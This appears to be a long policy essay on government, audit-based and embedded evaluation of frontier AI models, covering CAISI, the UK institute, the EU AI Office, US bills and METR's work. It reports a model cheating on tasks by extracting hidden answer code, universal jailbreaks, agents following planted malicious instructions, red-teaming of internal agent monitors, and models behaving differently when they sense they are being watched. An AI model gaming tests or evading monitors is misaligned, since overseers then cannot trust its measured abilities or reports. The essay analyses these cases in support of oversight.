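One argument for government testing is that an evaluator may need classified information to tell whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI, the US government's testing institute, can test companies' models in classified settings, with help from a group of national security experts across government. Private contractors can also get security clearances, so the need for classified information supports government control of these tests more than it supports having civil servants carry out every one.

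*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) objects to a system in which public safety depends on which chief executive is in charge. Voters can at least remove a government. But elected politicians can silence an agency that answers to them, and in 2026 the US government restricted what CAISI could publish.

A critique of one federal blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), points out that there are only about five frontier companies. Government testing could also be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors from scratch. But it would need a much larger CAISI, because a rule requiring CAISI's assessment is effective only if the agency can keep up with every frontier release.

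### The British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI both test frontier models before release, and neither can legally compel a company to cooperate. CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency inside the US Commerce Department. By November 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's budget at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80–90 million. The British institute also has more than three times CAISI's staff, so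 it has nearly twice as much money per employee for salaries and computing.

CAISI has still done a lot of testing, completing more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since its first agreements with companies. Those agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies, not including Meta.

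The agreements cover joint research and tests before and after release. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and some of the models it tested had still not been released. But the agreements are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so a company can ignore what CAISI finds.

The British institute has tested many of the same companies' models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and publishes some of its results. Transformer notes that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. This suggests that CAISI found fewer, but companies choose what goes into a system card, and CAISI may have reported classified findings privately.

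The British institute also has more influence at home. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. CAISI had only a peripheral role when the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, although its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline. Transformer attributes that decision to a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. The US government could evidently stop a model without any new testing law, but it relied little on its own testers when it did so.

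### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the other two lack. Under the AI Act, it can demand a developer's documents. If those don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, it can run its own evaluation of the model and require the developer to provide access through an interface or share the source code. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

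A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the office, and its members must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model. An alert can lead to an evaluation, which the Commission can appoint panel members to carry out.

These powers are new, so the office has had little time to build a record. They are also designed for investigations, and in ordinary cases the office relies on the safety reports that developers send it. The EU has the legal power to make a company open its model, but it still needs people who can run a demanding test once the company has done so.

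### Two government tests

The British institute's test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows what a well-funded public evaluator can do. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute found that the model was the best in the world at individual cyber tasks and could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

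The institute then tested whether OpenAI's safeguards would keep those abilities from ordinary users. After six hours of work, its experts found a universal jailbreak that could have given anyone access to the abilities.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, compared three of the Chinese company's open-weight models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In simulated tasks, AI agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

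These differences are large, and an official choosing software for a government department could use them. But the DeepSeek models were open-weight, so CAISI didn't need the company's permission to test them. NIST's list of CAISI's work suggests that the later published evaluations are also mostly of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI has told the public least about the unreleased American models, where its special access matters most.

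### The dispute over GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public soon after the British test. The company relied on safeguards to block dangerous cyber requests from ordinary users, but let vetted customers make some of those requests through its Trusted Access programme. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, a model with similar or slightly better hacking skills.

OpenAI said it had dealt with the jailbreak and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. The British institute could not verify this for itself. Transformer accepts that the safeguards may be sound and that monitoring and account bans add protection. But it argues that OpenAI was "grading its own homework" and that no developer should make the final decision to release such a model.

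The institute's work was useful even without legal power, because OpenAI responded to the jailbreak it found. But the public had no independent check of the repair, and another six hours of testing might have exposed a remaining weakness. A law could require developers to give the government's testers the final version and enough time to repeat any test the model had failed. This would be a smaller step than giving the government a veto over every release.

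The US government moved towards a veto anyway. Within months, it delayed and then approved GPT-5.6, again with only a peripheral role for CAISI. Hatheway's objection to a review "without consequence" no longer applies to the whole American system, but consequences can be arbitrary if they don't depend on test results.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The bills differ on who would do the testing.

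| Bill | Who evaluates the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft; Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies, testing before internal or external deployment | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |

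Only the SAFE AI Act fully reflects the case for government testing. It would also require companies to give evaluators the earliest access, before using a new model internally.

The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July and since revised, gives more detail on how private verification would work. According to BillTrack50, licensed organisations would continually assess the largest developers. PolicyRisk adds that the bill included annual audits and rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest, and that it gave Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, a role in monitoring whether there were enough verifiers. Fathom, which supports the approach, argues that competing organisations can improve their methods faster than a law can, and that the government can revoke the licence of any organisation whose work proves unreliable.

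The case for competition among verifiers is weaker when there are only about five large customers, since a verifier that offends one could lose a large share of its business. Government evaluators don't have that problem, but they need public money. If the SAFE AI Act placed ten evaluators in each of five companies, at a total cost of $400,000 per person per year, the program would cost $20 million a year. That is more than CAISI's whole budget, and it doesn't include computing power or staff to review the results.

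Congress has considered amounts on this scale separately from the three bills. In June, a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would give CAISI a permanent basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most a procedural rule allowed. Obernolte thinks CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which would be slightly more than the British institute's funding.

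The SAFE AI Act would also be slow to take effect. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they wouldn't apply until July 2028. In the meantime, the administration is relying on a voluntary accord under which companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

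### Access that companies can withdraw

Critics point out that public testing in the UK and US depends on companies' goodwill, just as private testing does. A company that dislikes an institute's findings could give it less time with the next model, or none. Hatheway also doubts that CAISI is independent, since it calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government and works through voluntary agreements.

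Governments have more leverage over AI companies than a nonprofit such as METR does, because they buy AI products, control exports and can threaten legislation. But some governments and agencies have less leverage than others. In April 2026, the US National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, while the agency that helps defend civilian government networks reportedly had no access. Central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried that Anthropic had left them behind by limiting Mythos to American organisations and the British institute.

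The obvious remedy is a legal right of access, which the EU has. Most other countries have neither frontier companies of their own nor a market as large as the EU's, so their realistic choice is to share results with a government that has access.

### Findings that stay secret

In June 2026, the Trump administration told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that this was a pause while officials carried out a new executive order on AI. The government finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but hadn't released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

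NIST's list shows that some work still appeared, including a joint project with the British institute, a draft guide to measuring human uplift, and work on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. But politicians from both parties objected. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about the order to stop publishing. In August, the Democratic representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek had covered.

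Some secrecy about jailbreaks is justified, and federal officials can act on a report that nobody else sees. But without access to that report, state legislators, foreign governments and academics are left with the company's own account. An agency could publish the version it tested, how long it had for testing, the type of test and the overall result, while withholding the dangerous prompts. The public learned from the British institute's findings on GPT-5.5, for example, that a universal jailbreak existed and how long it took to find, but not how to use it.

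### Harms outside national security

CAISI focuses on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Hatheway argues that an independent research system should also examine data privacy and the integrity of information, and proposes a network of institutes at universities and nonprofits with their own computing power and stable funding.

This is a good reason not to put all public money into government testing, but a weak reason to oppose the testing itself. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders with ordinary accounts already publish hundreds of results on bias. Few of these outsiders can safely check what information about weapons a model can provide. Governments can therefore add most by testing for dangers that can only be checked with secrecy or special access. They would still have to compel companies to disclose records of how people use chatbots.

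### Political control

CAISI's recent history is the best evidence against relying on a single government institute. In April 2026, the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Burns's replacement resigned after three months and that NIST's director took over temporarily. By November, officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (via ABC News).

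Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Others feared that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Both could happen, and a larger budget wouldn't help the public much if the White House suppressed the results.

Obernolte's bill would make CAISI harder to abolish. It also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Some legislators have discussed moving it to another department, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety testing. A permanent legal basis wouldn't by itself prevent a president from choosing a compliant director. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would protect the agency more directly. Governments can also reduce the risk by supporting more than one institute, since an American president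 can't stop the British one from publishing.

### Competing with industry pay

Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway, who attributes this to pay that universities can't match. Governments have trouble matching it too, and a right to inspect a model is less useful if the best evaluators work for the companies.

Still, people take these jobs for reasons besides money. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led language model alignment at OpenAI, and Transformer describes the center's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. Burns, a highly regarded researcher, was also willing to join from the industry, but the government then removed him, so higher pay would not have kept him there.

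## The case for evaluators who work inside the companies

Government institutes and private evaluators have mostly tested models that were nearly ready for release. Many evaluators now think even good tests at that stage are not enough, because some of the worst risks arise earlier, while a company is training a model or using it internally. They want to work inside the companies, with roughly the same access as staff, so they can study a model as it develops and see how the company manages it.

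### Why testing the finished model is too little

METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before the public can use them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) develops the point. A model with bad aims could act on them inside the company, for example by running copies of itself without permission or by corrupting the training of its successor. The danger also depends on what the company does. Its monitoring may not cover every place where staff use the model, or staff may ignore warning signs. Models also increasingly recognise tests. The behaviour behind July's break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development than the final version, and Apollo thinks tests of a final version could not have caught it.

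METR's check of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 is a good example of ordinary pre-deployment testing. METR had access to the model for 10 business days, with its reasoning visible, and ran a few tests (METR 2026). Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

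Reviewing a company's documents has limits too. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of later evidence. It could identify the weak survey from outside the company, but it would have needed Anthropic's help to get better data.

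For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. In separate three-week exercises, METR staff attacked the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and, with a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research, inside OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. An outsider with a customer account could not have found them, because customers have no access to those monitoring systems.

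### An auditing scheme for whole companies

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that outside auditors examine frontier companies as a whole. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also look at computing hardware and at how managers make safety decisions.

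The scheme has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at its risks. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

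AI companies change their models and products so often that an audit can become misleading within weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Periodic in-depth reviews would cover slow-moving matters such as governance, and automated checks would monitor the rest. A new release or serious incident would trigger an extra review. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The public might get a redacted report, while the company's board and in some cases regulators would get the full one.

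An audit doesn't require evaluators to stay at the company, but those who do are better placed to notice changes between reviews. The paper's long list of contributors includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which now do embedded work. These organizations have an interest in more auditing, although the paper also proposes accreditation and a body to police auditors, which would constrain them.

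### From pledges to contracts

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly committed the company to embedding outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors to do the same. In an essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks as a precedent.

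OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also called for embedded evaluators.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement with a deadline at the end of 2026, is less demanding. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the Accord's signatories pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could do that without giving anyone employee-level access.

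Evaluators tried to define the pledges before the companies wrote the contracts. On 18 September, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent of the company, keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with it.
- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
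- Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety, and must finish redacting within a set time.
- The company cannot retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding doesn't depend on pleasing it.
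- Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

On the same day, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

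On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators.

### How the terms compare

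Anthropic hosted six METR employees and gave them workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company can require some redactions but, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), cannot veto METR's conclusions.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower and differ from one another. The table compares two of them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic. It draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the terms Mowshowitz quotes.

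| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | Pledged as ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Selected models, some from partway through training; relevant training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one internal-only; raw reasoning; selected internal tests and past transcripts |
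| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments | Two reports, including questions Apollo couldn't assess | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto conclusions | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

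METR's first OpenAI assessment will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within the access it has agreed with OpenAI. The two have only tentatively agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internals, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers find and fix problems in training. Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

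The ban on publishing results about internal-only models undercuts one of the main reasons for embedding. If Transluce finds something alarming in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, it can't publish the finding. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on it, but the terms don't guarantee that any government will get a copy.

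Apollo's rules also restrict its conversations with company staff and what it can publish from them. Suppose an OpenAI engineer wants to tell an Apollo evaluator that a monitoring system was off for a week. If the engineer isn't on a pre-approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo can then publish the fact only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers might not learn what was left out.

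The evaluators have little power to make the arrangements last. Apollo's and Transluce's pilots end within months, and although Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027, they have not settled the details. Gyges argues that METR has no authority at Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. The evaluators do have the right to describe the conditions they work under. Transluce, for example, will publish which requests for further access OpenAI declined. A company that restricts its evaluators will therefore lose some of its reputation, but these terms do not require it to continue the arrangement.

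### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The most detailed result of this kind of access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development. If each model helps to build a better one, progress could outpace regulators. Outsiders can't easily measure the speedup because much of the evidence is in internal records and unreleased models.

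The work ran for about eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. It began before Amodei's pledge, so it tests deep access in general rather than the exact October terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year of one person's work. The evaluators interviewed about 15 employees.

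Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, computing use, staffing figures, employee surveys and forecasts for a future model. METR also learned when models became available to most employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

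Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) described Anthropic as developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is broader than METR's, which covered only well-specified tasks, and progress on those may not carry over to more open-ended work.

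The public part of the calculation uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not METR's choices about how to analyse them, and other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

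METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Inside access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. According to Brinsa, the public version of the August risk report said AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative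 than "less than two".

The difference matters because two is close to a threshold in Anthropic's own policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

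METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Part of the uncertainty arises because METR compared the recent pace with an average that may include an unusually slow period, while Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained earlier rate. A pace twice the average could therefore fall short of the threshold.

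### What readers can and cannot check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reported that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where a redaction mattered, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

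The missing evidence includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. This matters for policy because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Readers cannot see the analysis behind that finding, and METR acknowledged that they had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

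Readers can examine the benchmark analysis, including how its result changes with different assumptions. From the released models alone, they could argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's chart also shows scores for internal models, which make a lasting acceleration look more likely. But nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the tests on those models.

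Readers also can't check whether the company's internal records were complete. METR depended on material that Anthropic supplied, and only an AAL-4 audit, on Brundage and colleagues' scale, could rule out serious deception. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on the question, so the public knows only that the check didn't happen.

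Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could accelerate the race that worries METR. But that is a much stronger reason to withhold the details from competitors than from officials who can protect secrets. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full assessment, by subpoena if necessary.

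The assessment still gave policymakers evidence that they could not have got by testing released models. They already had Anthropic's public statement that the factor was below two. They now also have an outside estimate with a range and an account of the disagreement within the team, and they know that Anthropic expressed less certainty in its private report than in its public one.

### Is this the access the companies promised?

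Many safety researchers say that OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Evaluators use conversations with employees to find out what they have overlooked. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

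OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. This would be a fair defence of a pilot, but that isn't what Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and praises the choice of evaluators, but notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

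OpenAI does better on the Forum's condition that companies admit several organisations, since its four evaluators study different questions. Anthropic promised METR broader access, but the redactions in the November assessment removed much of what readers would need to judge it. The Forum would allow some of these redactions if they protected intellectual property or public safety.

Gyges makes a more basic objection to Amodei's comparison with bank supervision. A bank supervisor has government backing, while METR is a small nonprofit with close social ties to AI companies' staff. Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026), an article for the law and policy site Just Security, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

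Gyges is right that METR cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything, but METR's November assessment contradicted the emphasis of the company's public report on a sensitive question. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that embedding METR only helps Anthropic avoid scrutiny. For policymakers, embedded evaluators are more useful as a source of evidence than as a substitute for a regulator. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests, and the redactions make METR's work hard to repeat.

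The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The paper cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. OpenAI's first embedded assessments are open to the same criticism. They concentrate on whether models deceive or undermine their developers and whether the company would notice, and leave out harms such as users' emotional dependence on chatbots.

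## The case that research capacity is not the main constraint

Supporters of access, legal protection, public computing power, government testing and embedded evaluators all expect policymakers to learn much more once outside researchers have more capacity. Some sceptics say that the tests are too crude for extra access to help. Others say that researchers can already answer most questions with open-weight models, or that developers are better placed than outsiders to find faults and only need to disclose more. Another objection is that politics is the real obstacle, but this concerns what officials do with evidence once they have it.

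### Three estimates for one model

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 illustrates the limits of testing. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its coding software, and answers to a risk questionnaire. This access was much more than a customer gets, but METR still couldn't reliably measure how capable the model was.

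METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that researchers record how long human experts take on a range of tasks, then estimate how the model's chance of success changes with that time. A model with a horizon of 11 hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert 11 hours, however long the model itself takes. Someone who needs more reliable work can use an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

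GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
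|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

How researchers score cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take an expert 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the researchers leave those attempts out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The 50% horizon is therefore below 16 hours under the first method, which is the usual one, and above 16 hours under the other two.

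METR didn't consider any of its figures a robust measurement. Its usual method could understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks, which helps to explain why the interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

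METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. Its own test had failed, so it had to rely on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI's legal and communications teams also had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information.

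### Access without a reliable test

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) summarises the sceptics' argument. An evaluator can learn little about a risk from model weights, transcripts and internal reports without a sound method for drawing conclusions from them. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what the test measured, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often use to support inflated claims about AI reasoning. Time horizons raise the same problem, since even a precise score on software tasks is only indirect evidence about whether a model could run a research programme.

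The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) reported that there was no agreed set of methods for evaluating foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. AI agents have since made evaluation harder. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop on testing agents, concluded that many existing practices are ill-suited to systems that act on their own over time and pursue open-ended goals. Huo's NPR report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes widespread questions about the state of evaluation science.

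Krywko writes in the *Scientific American* article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is still no standard for a rigorous audit of an AI company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. He is arguing for a different kind of access, but his argument also suggests that an evaluator could learn little from a company that opened its archives.

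Krywko also describes a Transluce experiment that raises a problem for evaluators of every kind. The researchers gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but when the person appeared to work for an AI company, the models tended to give more cautious answers, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field doesn't really know how to solve this. Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed, but Steinhardt objects that random samples of use don't help researchers anticipate new problems.

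Even in METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, some of the evidence was hard to interpret. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. A reader with the full report would know more but might still be unable to settle the question.

### Better tests also take capacity

The sceptics are right that access alone won't produce reliable answers. But they treat the science of testing as separate from research capacity, when developing better tests takes skilled people and money. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that the models had nearly saturated its expanded task set, so the tasks were becoming too easy to measure further progress. METR needed longer tasks, and somebody has to write them and measure how long they take a human.

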